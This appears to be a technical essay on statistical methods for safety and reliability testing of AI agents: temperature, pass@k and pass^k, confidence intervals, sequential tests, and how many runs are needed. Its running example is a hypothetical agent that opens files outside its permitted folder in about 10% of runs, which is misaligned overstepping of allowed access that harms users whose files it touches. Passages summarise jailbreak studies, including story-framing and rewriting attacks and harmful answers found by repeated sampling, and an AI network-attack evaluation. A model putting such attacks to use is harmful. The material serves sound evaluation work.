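If users can set the temperature, for instance through a programming interface or because they have the model's weights, the tester needs to test at several temperatures, including zero, the default and the highest value users can set. Compliance can rise or fall with temperature, so the worst result may occur anywhere in the range, and one or two values in between are worth testing too. With open weights there is no highest value, so the tester has to choose one at which the text is still coherent and state it with the result.

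The tester should also give a separate pass rate for each temperature. Larsen's overall flip rates of 18% to 28% combine four temperatures in equal shares, so they help show that settings matter but don't describe any product. If the folder agent runs at T = 0.7 for most users and T = 2 for a few, averaging its violation rates of 4.2% and 25% would hide the higher rate those few users face. If users can choose any temperature in the range, the verdict should depend on the one with the lowest pass rate.

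The main argument for testing at low temperature is that the results are stable. A test that gives the same answer each time is easy to compare between versions and unlikely to raise alarms by chance. Testing at zero would save a lot of money, because Larsen recommends more samples as the temperature rises. Larsen also advises developers to use lower temperatures in products where safety is critical, because the models' decisions varied least at those temperatures.

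But a stable result can still be unsafe. A model that complies with a harmful request every time has a perfect stability index of 1.0, the same as one that always refuses. In the two-token example, greedy decoding gives a stable result in both columns of the table, and in one of them the model complies every time. Larsen found the lowest compliance rate at T = 1, where the labels were least stable.

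The advice to release a product at a low temperature is sounder than the practice of testing it at one, because lowering the product's temperature changes what users get. When the logit for "refuse" is 3 higher than the logit for "comply", going from T = 1 to T = 0.3 cuts the chance of compliance from 4.7% to 0.005%. It also makes a user less likely to get a compliant answer by asking again. Of 3,504 pairs of model and request, Larsen found 454 with at least one compliant answer in 20, and estimates that half of those 454 would take an average of two attempts or fewer to produce one. But where "comply" has the higher logit, a lower temperature makes the violation more likely, and under greedy decoding nearly every user who sends that request gets a harmful answer at the first attempt.

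If the team releases the folder agent at a low temperature, it should test the agent at that temperature, and it may then need many more runs to see a violation at all. If it keeps T = 1, a greedy run can still be a quick extra check. A violation there shows that the agent leaves the folder when it always picks the most likely token, and the team can fix that before doing the sampled runs. If the greedy run shows no violation, the team should still do the sampled runs.

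## Passing at least once versus passing every time

After ten sampled runs of the folder test, a team may have nine passes and one failure, and it still has to decide what to report. Two common metrics summarize mixed results like these, and their names differ by a single character. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs passes, and pass^k is the chance that all k runs pass. If runs are independent and each passes with probability p, then

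pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

With p = 0.9, the folder agent has a pass@3 of 99.9% and a pass^3 of 72.9%. At k = 1 the two metrics are equal, and many papers call the ordinary pass rate pass@1. For any agent that passes some runs and fails others, pass@k rises toward 100% and pass^k falls toward zero as k grows.

Pass@k became popular through a 2021 OpenAI paper on models that write code. The metric suits code generation because a programmer can ask for several programs, test each one and keep one that works, wasting only computing time on the rest.

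Pass^k comes from τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark of customer-service agents. Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026) use it in *AgentWorld*, a system that tests agents on simulated customers. An airline can't let an agent change a passenger's booking three times and keep the best result, so the agent has to get each request right the first time.

El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, say that pass@k measures capability and pass^k measures reliability. But for one test case with independent runs, both metrics increase with the per-run pass probability p, so they rank any two agents the same way. The rankings can differ when test cases vary in difficulty or when runs are not independent.

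### Estimating the metrics from a limited number of runs

The tester doesn't know p, only that c of n runs passed. The simplest estimate puts the measured pass rate c/n into the formulas, which gives (c/n)^k for pass^k. This is the plug-in estimate, and El Filali and Bedar use it as their definition of the metric. The alternative counts combinations:

- pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

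Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The second formula gives the share of those choices that contain only passes.

The two estimates of pass^k can be far apart. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of an agent that passes 8 of 10 runs. Their combinatorial formula gives a pass^8 of 2.2%, while the plug-in estimate is 0.8^8, or 16.8%.

There are 45 ways to draw eight of the ten results without replacement, and only one leaves out both failures, so the chance of drawing only passes is 1/45, or 2.2%. The plug-in estimate corresponds to putting each result back before drawing the next, so the chance of a pass stays at 80% for every draw.

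Agarwal and colleagues interpret the 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row all have a good experience. If the agent's true pass rate is 80%, that chance is 16.8%. But the combinatorial formula is correct on average. If many teams each ran this agent ten times, their combinatorial estimates would average 16.8%, whereas their plug-in estimates would average 28.7%. The plug-in average is too high because, when c/n is raised to the eighth power, lucky results push the estimate up more than unlucky ones push it down.

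The combinatorial formula is little help to a single team with ten runs, because it can give only four values for pass^8, the probability that eight runs all pass: 0%, 2.2%, 20% and 100%. The remedy is to do many more than k runs. With 80 passes in 100 runs, the formula gives 15.6%, close to the 16.8% from raising the pass rate to the eighth power.

*AgentWorld* also shows how coarse the estimates are in practice. Agarwal and colleagues ran a customer-support agent on a refund question 16 times with each of four simulated customer personalities, such as impatient or anxious. The agent passed 14 or 15 times with each personality, a pass rate of 0.88 or 0.94, and the pass^8 estimates ranged from 23% to 50%. One additional pass in 16 runs more than doubled the estimate, so the apparent difference between customers may be chance.

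### Why an average pass rate can't be raised to the power k

Suppose an agent always passes one of a suite's two test cases and passes the other half the time. Its average pass rate is 75%, and raising that to the fourth power gives 32% for pass^4, the chance of passing all four runs. But its pass^4 is 100% on the first test case and 6% on the second, which averages 53%. Using the average pass rate overestimates pass@4, the chance of passing at least one of four runs, giving 99.6% when the true average is 96.9%. The tester has to calculate each metric for each test case and then average the results.

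Several pieces about agents quote a pass@3 of 97% and a pass^3 of 34%, which are the values for p = 0.7. El Filali and Bedar present them that way, and so does Schmid in the blog post *Pass@k vs Pass^k*, using an imaginary flight-rebooking agent. Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar (2026), in *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)*, instead attribute the figures to "empirical testing" of one agent on a set of tasks. They don't name the agent or the tasks or give the number of runs, and they cite only an article by Digital Applied.

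The 97.3% pass@3 and 34.3% pass^3 were probably not measured, because together they require the agent to pass each test case in exactly 70% of runs. If difficulty varies across cases, the average pass@3 is lower and the average pass^3 is higher than in a uniform suite with the same average pass rate. Rounding allows for a little variation, but real suites vary much more.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) measures the difference between passing at least once and passing every time. Its benchmark, Thinkingbox, has 507 office tasks in areas such as hotel bookings, insurance claims and IT support. In each task, an agent talks to a simulated customer and uses tools to work with a company's database. A program then checks whether the database has all the required changes and no others. In 30 tasks, the agent's final message must also meet requirements. Li and colleagues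 ran each of 18 models 20 times on every task, resetting the database before each attempt.

The table gives their results for three models. The last column shows what pass^20 would be if the model had the same pass rate on every task.

| Model | pass@1 | pass^20 | pass^20 with a uniform pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 47.53% | 0.03% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 17.60% | 0.0015% |
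| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 10.93% | 0.0002% |

Qwen3.8-27B also has a pass@20 of 89.35%. So it passed about 11% of the tasks every time, failed about 11% every time, and gave mixed results on the remaining 78%, which would be flaky tests by the usual definition. Some of the variation may come from the simulated customer, whose replies can also differ between runs.

The three models rank in the same order under pass@1 and pass^20, but the gap between Claude Opus 5 and Kimi-K3 grows from 9 points to 30. Mixing metrics could easily mislead a reader, since Qwen3.8-27B's pass@20 is higher than Claude Opus 5's pass@1.

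Two agents can rank differently on pass@k and pass^k if their failures are spread differently across test cases. Suppose agent A always passes the same 60% of test cases and always fails the rest, while agent B passes each test case in 70% of runs. B is ahead on pass@1 (70% to 60%) and pass@3 (97% to 60%), but A is ahead on pass^3 (60% to 34%). A team that can tell in advance which tasks A fails can give it only the others and rely on the results, but it would have to check B's work on every task.

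### Runs that share hidden conditions

The same arithmetic applies when the conditions of a single test case change between runs. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) models agents as chains of steps with fixed probabilities. It proves that if several runs share a hidden condition that affects the pass rate, pass^k is higher, and pass@k lower, than the formulas for independent runs predict from the average pass rate.

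In the earlier example, the download server is down on half of all days and the average pass rate is 90%. The chance that thirty runs on a single day all pass is 50%, compared with 4% if the runs were independent.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* proposes comparing the measured pass^k with the measured pass rate raised to the power k. A large positive gap suggests that the runs are not independent. Testers should make this comparison one test case at a time, because differences in difficulty across a suite also produce a gap, as in the Thinkingbox results.

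The tester also has to keep each day's runs together. If runs from many days go into one pool, the combinatorial formula mixes good days with bad ones and the gap mostly disappears. With ten runs on each of 50 days, the team should see about 17 days on which all ten pass if the runs are independent, and about 28 with the unreliable server. Groups of three runs would be too small to show the difference, since the expected share of groups with no failures is 73% with independent runs and 76% with the unreliable server.

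Some shared conditions come from the test itself. El Filali and Bedar warn that leftover files or a full disk can make several runs fail together, which may look like a decline in the agent's ability. These problems should be fixed in the test setup. The test should still cover an unreliable server that users also depend on.

### Three kinds of claim about misbehavior

In the folder test, a pass means only that the agent did nothing forbidden, whereas so far it has meant that the agent did something useful. A team that reruns failures and accepts a later pass may report a pass@3 of 99.9%, but the later pass doesn't undo a run in which the agent opened someone's files. The useful number is the chance of at least one violation in k runs, which is 1 − pass^k.

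Which runs a tester needs depends on the claim. The table uses the folder agent.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | Evidence that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can leave its folder | One confirmed violation | None that is conclusive, since clean runs may just be lucky |
| The agent leaves its folder in about 10% of runs | The number of violations and the number of runs | A count too far from 10% to be chance |
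| The agent does not leave its folder | Every run clean, over many runs | One confirmed violation |

Even a long series of clean runs only limits how high the violation rate can plausibly be.

Tests for dangerous skills, such as writing a program that breaks into a computer, are also meant to show whether a model can do something at all. One working program is enough to show the skill, so pass@k is a sensible metric and the tester has good reason to make k large. Even a hundred failures don't establish that the model lacks the skill.

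Testers often mistakenly use evidence for one claim to support another. Angell and colleagues' figures for 10,000 answers per request, for example, support a claim of the first kind but not the second.

### One hundred answers and three judges

"Confirmed" matters in the first row because a judge has more chances to make a mistake when there are more answers to label. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how large this effect can be. They sent 50 harmful requests, in their original wording, to Llama 2-7B-Chat, an older open-weight model, and collected 100 answers to each at a temperature of 0.8. They counted a request as a successful attack if at least one of its 100 answers counted as one.

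| Judge | What it counts as success | Share of the 50 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | An answer without any phrase from a list of refusals | 100% |
| Trained classifier | A risk score above 0.5 for the answer that a separate program picked out | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B with written instructions | An answer that doesn't refuse and is specific and convincing enough | 50% |

In the main part of the study, where each request got a single answer, all three judges gave this model a success rate of 0%. The measured success rate therefore depends heavily on both the number of answers and the choice of judge.

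The keyword result is largely an artifact, because an incoherent answer contains no refusal and so counts as a success. Nguyen and colleagues found such answers among the 100.

The 50% figure is more believable. One of the researchers read the answers and estimated that about 42% of requests had at least one truly harmful answer, and the researcher's judgments mostly agreed with those of the Qwen3 judge. Nguyen and colleagues call the estimate informal and subjective. They ran the experiment only once, on one small model.

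If all 50 requests were equally risky, a 0.7% chance of a harmful answer each time would be enough to produce a 50% success rate after 100 answers. Nguyen and colleagues hypothesize that safety training may make harmful answers rarer without ruling them out.

The study also found that the number of attempts can reverse a ranking. On another model, Vicuna-7B, an attack that wraps the request in a science-fiction story succeeded on 32% of requests with one answer each, while an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% with up to 25 answers each. When the researchers allowed both attacks at most five answers, the story attack rose to 66% and the rewriting attack fell to 16%. The second test also reduced the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

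If every request had a 32% chance of success per answer under the story attack, at least one of five answers would succeed on 85% of requests. The observed rate was 66%, which suggests that some requests are much easier to get through than others.

### Rules between one pass and all passes

A team can also require some number of passes between one and k. The table gives the chance of meeting each of four such requirements in five independent runs.

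| True pass rate | At least one of five | At least three | At least four | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | almost 100% | 99.999% | 99.9% | 95.1% |
| 90% (the folder agent) | 99.999% | 99.1% | 91.9% | 59.0% |
| 50% | 96.9% | 50% | 18.8% | 3.1% |
| 20% | 67.2% | 5.8% | 0.7% | 0.03% |

A majority rule distinguishes agents that usually pass from agents that usually fail. It suits repeated labels from a judge, where a run either contains a violation or doesn't, and the majority is more likely to be right than a single label. It is a poor rule for the folder test, because the agent leaves its folder in one run out of ten and still passes by majority 99.1% of the time. More runs would bring this closer to 100%.

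G-Pass@k generalizes these rules. The tester chooses what share of the k runs must pass, and rounds this up to a whole number r. Given c passes in n runs, the estimate is

Σ C(c, j) × C(n−c, k−j) / C(n, k), with j running from r to k.

The chance that k randomly chosen runs include at least r passes is the sum, for j from r to k, of the chance that they include exactly j passes. This chance is pass@k when r = 1 and pass^k when r = k. If an agent passed 8 of 10 runs, five of those runs chosen at random always include at least three passes. They include at least four 78% of the time and five 22% of the time.

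With a large k, G-Pass@k becomes a test of whether an agent's pass rate exceeds the required share. If the share is 95%, then over thousands of runs an agent with a 97% pass rate will nearly always meet it, and the folder agent will nearly always miss it.

In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) argue against using any of these metrics to rank models. They ran 11 models 80 times on each question of four mathematics competitions and measured how many runs the ranking took to settle. On one competition, rankings by average pass rate took about 44 runs per question on average to settle, and rankings by pass@k took about 70. On another, the figures were 27 and 49. On the remaining two, the pass@k rankings often hadn't settled after 80 runs.

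In simulations with known true pass rates, pass^k and G-Pass@k also needed more runs than the average. This makes sense because a metric based on groups of k runs magnifies small differences in the number of passes, as in the refund example.

Hariri and colleagues treat the ranking by average pass rate as the correct one. Pass^k may rank models differently because it rewards consistency, and they count this difference as an error. Their result supports using the average when the tester wants to know the average, but it doesn't show that pass^k is a bad measure of how often an agent gets through k tasks without a failure.

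Even the average pass rate takes repeated runs to measure reliably. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs of three models on SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. The pass rate measured from a single run of each task could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run, so a reported improvement of two or three points may be chance.

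### How evaluation tools combine runs

A tester may pick one of these rules without noticing, because evaluation software has to combine repeated runs somehow. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source evaluation framework, has one setting for the number of runs per test case, called epochs, and another for combining their scores, called the reducer, which defaults to the mean.

The table shows the scores that several of Inspect's reducers would give two agents after ten runs each, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

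| Reducer | Nine passes in ten | Two passes in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Most common score | 1 | 0 |
| Highest score | 1 | 1 |
| pass_at_3 (the combinatorial pass@3) | 1 | 0.53 |
| at_least_10 (at least ten passes) | 0 | 0 |

The highest score suits a test of whether a model can do something useful or dangerous at all. In the folder test, it would hide every violation unless all ten runs had one. The opposite rule requires every run to pass, so any violation fails the test case. The mean keeps the most information, since a reader who knows the number of runs can work out how many passed and apply a different rule.

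Wattamwar and colleagues plan to add repeated runs to their testing software and show pass@k, pass^k and confidence intervals side by side, which would make it harder to quote only the flattering number. The report should also name its estimator, because two tools can give 2.2% and 16.8% for the same ten runs.

### Choosing k from expected use

In a blog post, Brooker (2026) calls pass@k "exponentially forgiving" because almost anything looks good at some fairly low k. In his example, a six-sided die that passes by rolling a six has a pass@1 of 17%, a pass@10 of 84% and a pass@17 of 95%. Pass^k has the opposite weakness, since an agent with a 99% pass rate has a pass^100 of only 37%. A tester who chooses k after seeing the results can therefore make an agent look good or bad.

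The choice should depend on how people will use the system. Brooker accepts pass@k for simple tasks with a reliable automatic check and no person waiting for the answer. In that case, k is the number of attempts the product will make. If an agent writes a program, runs the tests and tries up to four times, pass@4 is the chance that the user gets a working program, as long as the tests catch bad programs and a failed attempt does no damage. The folder agent doesn't meet the last condition, because a later clean run doesn't undo an earlier violation.

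With harmful requests, k is the number of attempts an attacker can make. If each answer has a 0.7% chance of being harmful, an attacker has a 7% chance of getting at least one harmful answer in ten attempts and a 50% chance in a hundred. Limiting repeated requests therefore lowers the risk even if the model stays the same.

For pass^k, k is the number of times someone relies on the agent over a period in which a single failure would matter. Brooker notes that people also use agents for multi-step work and are satisfied only if every step succeeds. If the folder agent does five tasks for a customer in a week, it has a 59% chance of getting through the week without a violation.

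The team can also choose how likely a period without failures should be and calculate the pass rate the agent needs. This threshold doesn't depend on the agent's current behavior. For a 95% chance that k independent runs all pass, the pass rate must be at least 0.95^(1/k).

| Runs that must all be clean | Pass rate needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 99.0% |
| 30 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 99.995% |

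If a company gives the agent 1,000 tasks a day and wants 19 days out of 20 to be free of violations, it can accept only about one violation in 20,000 tasks.

Pass^k treats all failures alike, so El Filali and Bedar overstate its value when they call it the true measure of whether an agent is ready to work without human supervision. A refund agent that fails by handing a difficult case to a person may have the same pass^k as one that fails by paying the wrong customer. With a separate test case for each kind of failure, the team can set a high k for wrong payments and a low k for unnecessary handovers.

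The number of runs in expected use, k, is also different from n, the number of runs in the test. A team that cares about 1,000 clean runs in a row doesn't need to observe many such series. If the runs are independent, it can estimate the pass rate p and calculate the chance of a clean series as p^k. But a small error in p can change the result a lot. A pass rate of 99.9% gives a 37% chance of 1,000 clean runs, while 99.8% gives 14%. A report that lists the passes and runs for each test case lets readers with a different use in mind choose their own k.

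## How many runs one test case needs

A team can work out from expected use what pass rate the folder agent needs, but it has to judge from a limited number of runs whether the agent reaches that rate. Any rule for judging this will sometimes be wrong, and the number of runs largely determines how often.

### A verdict as a decision rule

To turn runs into a verdict, a team has to choose a threshold θ (the pass rate the test case must reach), a number of runs n, and the number of violations it will accept in those runs. The verdict can then be wrong in two ways: a false alarm is a "fail" verdict on an agent that meets the threshold, and a missed failure is a "pass" verdict on an agent that doesn't.

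The table shows how often the team will be wrong about each of three agents if it sets the threshold at 95% and does 20 independent runs.

| Violations accepted in 20 runs | False alarms, agent with a 99% pass rate | False alarms, agent with a 95% pass rate | Missed failures, folder agent (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.2% | 64.2% | 12.2% |
| 1 | 1.7% | 26.4% | 39.2% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 7.5% | 67.7% |
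| 3 | almost 0 | 1.6% | 86.7% |

Accepting one violation in 20 runs, which matches the 5% threshold, fails an agent exactly at the threshold about a quarter of the time and passes the folder agent 39% of the time. Every other rule in the table reduces one of these errors only by increasing the other.

More runs reduce both. If p₁ is a pass rate below the threshold that the team wants to catch, the number of runs it needs is roughly

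n ≈ [z_α √(θ(1−θ)) + z_β √(p₁(1−p₁))]² / (θ−p₁)².

Here α is the false-alarm rate at the threshold and β is the missed-failure rate at p₁. The values z_α and z_β come from the normal distribution and are 1.645 for an error rate of 5% and 1.282 for 10%. With a threshold of 95% and both error rates at 5%, the team needs about 290 runs to catch an agent with a 90% pass rate and about 5,600 to catch one with a 94% pass rate. So besides setting a threshold, the team has to decide how far below it an agent's pass rate must be before missing the failure matters.

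### What clean runs rule out

Many teams use the simplest rule, which is to pass the agent if every run is clean. Since n independent runs are all clean with probability (1 − q)^n, the team can find the violation rate at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If the true rate were any higher, the clean series would be even less likely. This is what it means to rule out higher rates at 95% confidence. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the agent's rate is below the limit, because that chance also depends on how common good and bad agents are.

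| Runs, all clean | Violation rates ruled out | Chance of seeing a violation if q is 10% | Chance if q is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 95% | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | above 63% | 27% | 3% |
| 10 | above 26% | 65% | 10% |
| 20 | above 14% | 88% | 18% |
| 29 | above 9.8% | 95% | 25% |
| 59 | above 5% | 99.8% | 45% |
| 299 | above 1% | almost 100% | 95% |

An agent that leaves its folder more than half the time can still produce three clean runs. Twenty-nine runs will usually include at least one violation by the folder agent, but for an agent with a 1% violation rate, all twenty-nine will be clean about three times in four.

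If a test passes every time in more than about 20 runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is close to 3 divided by the number of runs. t0yv0 estimates that it takes roughly 30,000 runs without a failure to be confident that a test fails no more than once in 10,000 runs. t0yv0 adds that engineers who say they tested something ten times may be accepting an unreliable test.

The same formula gives the number of clean test runs a team needs to support a promise about how the agent will perform in use. For a 95% chance that k runs in a row are clean, the agent needs a pass rate of 0.95^(1/k). Showing at 95% confidence that it reaches that rate takes about 58 × k clean runs. To promise a 95% chance of a clean week to a customer who gives the agent five tasks a week, the team needs about 292 clean runs. To promise a 95% chance of a clean day to a company with 1,000 tasks a day,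 it needs more than 58,000.

### Pass, fail and inconclusive

When some runs pass and others fail, the team can calculate a confidence interval, a range of pass rates compatible with the results. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) treats repeated runs of one task as independent draws with a fixed pass rate p. The measured pass rate then has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n), where n is the number of runs. For the folder agent, the standard error is 6.7 percentage points with 20 runs and 3 points with 100.

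Bhardwaj's framework, AgentAssay, uses the Wilson interval, which contains every pass rate that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the measured rate. An interval built this way contains the true pass rate in about 95% of experiments. The verdict depends on where the interval lies:

- pass, if the whole interval is at or above the threshold
- fail, if the whole interval is below the threshold
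- inconclusive, if the threshold is inside the interval

In Bhardwaj's example, the threshold is 85% and 90% of the runs pass. The table adds a threshold of 95%. (Bhardwaj prints slightly different limits for the intervals, but they lead to the same verdicts.)

| Passes | 95% interval | Verdict at a threshold of 85% | Verdict at a threshold of 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 of 50 | 78.6% to 95.7% | inconclusive | inconclusive |
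| 90 of 100 | 82.6% to 94.5% | inconclusive | fail |
| 180 of 200 | 85.1% to 93.4% | pass | fail |

At 200 runs the agent passes the 85% threshold by a hair, and one pass fewer would have left the verdict inconclusive.

The third verdict prevents a team from treating weak evidence as a pass. With three clean runs, the lower end of the Wilson interval is 44%, so AgentAssay doesn't return a pass at any sensible threshold. A 95% threshold requires at least 73 clean runs. The earlier table gives 59 because it puts the whole 5% error on one side, while the Wilson interval here allows about 2.5% on each side.

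However, the rule limits only how often verdicts are wrong, and a team may wait a long time for a verdict. The folder agent meets an 85% threshold, but in 200 runs it has only a 56% chance of a "pass", and nearly all the other results will be inconclusive. Raising that chance to 90% takes about 470 runs.

A team also needs to decide beforehand whether an inconclusive result blocks a release. Blocking means somebody has to pay for more runs, but without it, an agent tested with too few runs can never be stopped. Blocking is safer in a test of whether an agent opens other people's files.

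### Why stopping at a good result misleads

Doing more runs after an inconclusive result and checking again breaks the guarantee if the team uses the same rule for every check.

Suppose the team requires a measured pass rate of at least 95% and plans 30 runs of the folder agent. The agent passes if it has at most one violation in the 30 runs, which happens 18% of the time. Suppose instead that an engineer checks after 10, 20 and 30 runs and stops as soon as the measured pass rate is at least 95%. The first ten runs are all clean 35% of the time. In another 13.5% of cases, the first ten runs contain one violation and the next ten contain none, so the engineer stops at 20 with 19 passes. Checking early therefore raises the agent's chance of passing from 18% to 48%, although the agent itself has not changed.

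The measured pass rate goes up and down as results arrive. If an engineer ends the test at a high point but continues it when the agent is doing badly, the agent gets several chances to pass by luck. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, call this practice "peeking" and warn that it invalidates the usual confidence intervals. Looking five times at evenly spaced points raises the false-alarm rate of a conventional test from 5% to about 14%.

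Bhardwaj's example would have the same problem if a team checked the results after 50, 100 and 200 runs and stopped at the first "pass". For an agent just below the threshold, this would roughly double the chance of a wrong "pass" compared with checking only once, after 200 runs.

A remedy is to use a stricter significance threshold at every look. Arviv and colleagues use a method that the statistician Stuart Pocock published in 1977 for clinical trials. The tester fixes the number of looks in advance and uses the same threshold for each, chosen to keep the total false-alarm rate at 5%. For five looks, the threshold is about 1.6%.

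Arviv and colleagues tried this on stored results for 206 models that work with images and text. Testing until the score was known to within 2.5 points either way used about 80% fewer examples than running the full set. The savings were measured on many different questions, each asked once, so they don't carry over directly to repeated runs of a single test case. The method also relies on the normal distribution, which is a poor approximation when violations are rare. An agent with a 1% violation rate averages one violation per 100 runs, and more than a third of 100-run batches have none.

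*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) defends a Bayesian approach instead. The tester starts with a prior, which is how likely each pass rate is before any runs, and updates it with the results. The updated probabilities depend only on the prior and the data, so the tester's reason for stopping doesn't affect them. Suppose half of the agents a team builds have a pass rate of 99% and the other half 90%. If an agent passes ten runs in a row, there is a 72% chance that its pass rate is 99%, whether the team planned ten runs or stopped because it liked the result.

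This is correct, but it doesn't protect the team from the engineer in the example. If all the team's agents are like the folder agent, the 72% is wrong, and stopping early still passes nearly half of them. The Bayesian calculation gives the probability that this agent is good, assuming the prior is right. For a rule that blocks releases, the team also needs to know the chance of passing a bad agent, and that chance does depend on when the tester stops. *Knowing When to Stop* acknowledges that the stopping decision can also be invalid if the model changes during the test.

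If a test case passes only with no violations in 59 runs, the team can stop at the first violation, because later runs can't change the verdict. The folder agent would fail this test after about 10 runs on average. But a test stopped this way is a poor basis for estimating the violation rate. For an agent whose true rate is 10%, dividing one by the number of runs gives 26% on average, because an early violation produces a very high figure.

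### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald developed a test in the 1940s that lets the tester check the results after every run. Bhardwaj adapts it to agents. The tester chooses two pass rates to tell apart, here 90% (acceptable) and 80% (unacceptable), and the error rates to allow, here 5% for false alarms and 10% for missed failures. The test tracks the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the results so far are at a pass rate of 80% than at 90%.

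1. Start with a ratio of 1.
2. After a pass, multiply the ratio by 0.8/0.9, or 0.889, because a pass is a little less likely from the worse agent.
3. After a violation, multiply it by 0.2/0.1, or 2, because the worse agent violates the rule twice as often.
4. Stop with a "pass" if the ratio falls to 0.1/0.95, or 0.105.
5. Stop with a "fail" if the ratio reaches 0.9/0.05, or 18.
6. Otherwise, do another run.

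The error rates determine the limits on the ratio. A ratio of 18 means the results are 18 times more probable from the worse agent, and a tester who fails an agent only when the ratio reaches 18 will rarely fail one with a 90% pass rate. The calculation accounts for the stopping rule, so checking the results after every run doesn't raise the error rates.

Twenty clean runs in a row bring the ratio down to 0.095 and end the test with a "pass". Five violations in a row bring it up to 32 and end the test with a "fail". One violation cancels about six clean runs, so an agent with one violation needs 25 clean runs to pass, or 26 runs in all.

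The average number of runs can be calculated from the logarithm of the ratio, which falls by 0.118 after a pass and rises by 0.693 after a violation. For an agent with a 90% pass rate, the logarithm falls by 0.0367 per run on average. It ends at about −2.25 in 95% of tests and about +2.89 in the other 5%, which averages to −1.99. Dividing −1.99 by −0.0367 gives an average of about 54 runs per test. The average for an agent with an 80% pass rate is also about 54.

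Bhardwaj's example gives different figures, with 109 runs for a test of fixed size, 52 for a sequential test of the good agent and 34 for a sequential test of the bad one. These numbers don't follow from Bhardwaj's own formulas. The figure of 109 matches a simpler formula that uses the variance at a pass rate of 85% for both agents, while Bhardwaj's formula for a fixed test gives about 189. That formula includes a factor of two that belongs in a comparison between two measured versions, where both measurements have errors. A test against a fixed threshold has only one measurement, and the formula at the start of this section gives about 101 runs. The sequential test therefore saves about 47% on average, not the 52% and 69% that Bhardwaj claims.

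Sequential testing saves more runs when the agent is far from both pass rates. An agent that passes 99% of runs needs about 21 runs on average, and one that passes half of them needs about 12. An agent in the middle, at about 85%, needs the most runs, roughly 80, and is almost equally likely to get either verdict. This is acceptable if the team doesn't mind which verdict such an agent gets. In Bhardwaj's experiments, which include 7,605 runs with five models, sequential testing cut the number of runs by 78%.

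The folder agent passes this test 95% of the time because the team accepts a 90% pass rate. For a rule that protects people's files, the team might instead compare 99.9% with 99%. Each pass then multiplies the ratio by only 0.991, while each violation multiplies it by 10. Two violations close together are enough to fail an agent, so the folder agent would usually fail after about 20 runs, but even a good agent needs 249 clean runs to pass.

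The test assumes that runs are independent and that the pass rate stays the same. In the earlier example, the agent never leaves its folder on days when the download server works, and leaves it in 20% of runs on other days. A tester who does the whole test on a day when the server works will always get a "pass" after exactly 20 runs, but on other days will get a "fail" about 90% of the time. The team should spread the runs over many days or test the two conditions separately.

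### Three samples and "95% reliability"

Published advice is often to use far fewer runs. Larsen recommends at least three samples per request "for 95% reliability", which readers could easily mistake for 95% confidence.

Larsen took the 20 answers that Llama 3.1 8B gave to each harmful request in the temperature experiment and treated their most common label as correct. Larsen then drew smaller random samples from the same 20 answers and checked whether each sample's most common label was correct. It was correct for 92.5% of requests with one answer, 95.1% with three, 96.3% with five and 97.8% with ten. Larsen notes that using all 20 always gives the correct label, because those answers define it.

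This procedure measures agreement with the majority label, which doesn't reveal a 10% violation rate. Suppose the folder agent has 2 violations in 20 runs. Its majority label is "clean", as it would be with nine violations. Three of the 20 runs drawn at random will have the same majority label 98.4% of the time, because the label changes only if both violations are drawn. By Larsen's measure, three runs are therefore an excellent test of this agent, although 71.6% of such draws contain no violation at all.

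The 95% is also an average over all requests, including many easy ones. In this part of the study, 68% of the requests received the same label in all 20 answers, so a single answer always matched. For the other 32%, one answer gave the wrong majority label about 23% of the time, and three answers did so about 15% of the time.

Larsen's abstract now recommends one sample under greedy decoding, three at low temperature, more at higher temperatures, and ten when a tester pools temperatures, but the study's conclusion still recommends three. Larsen reports that at higher temperatures it takes all five seeds to exceed 97% agreement. The correct label at those temperatures came from the same five answers, though, so five samples would reach 100% agreement whatever the model did, and the data can't show whether five are enough.

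The method does measure something narrower, how often a few answers give the label that most answers would give. This is useful for sorting requests into those a model usually refuses and those it usually doesn't.

In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), several models had no failures on a large majority of requests when each request was sampled three times at temperature zero. But three clean answers to one request rule out only failure rates above 63%, at 95% confidence. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found harmful answers at every temperature it tested and warns that three or fewer samples do not guarantee failure-free behavior.

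### A simulated attack finished in 3 of 10 attempts, then 6 of 10

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can attack simulated computer networks. One scenario, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later checkpoint (a newer saved version of the same model) finished in 6 of 10. AISI calls the newer checkpoint's results stronger and writes that "notable capability jumps" do not always require a new model.

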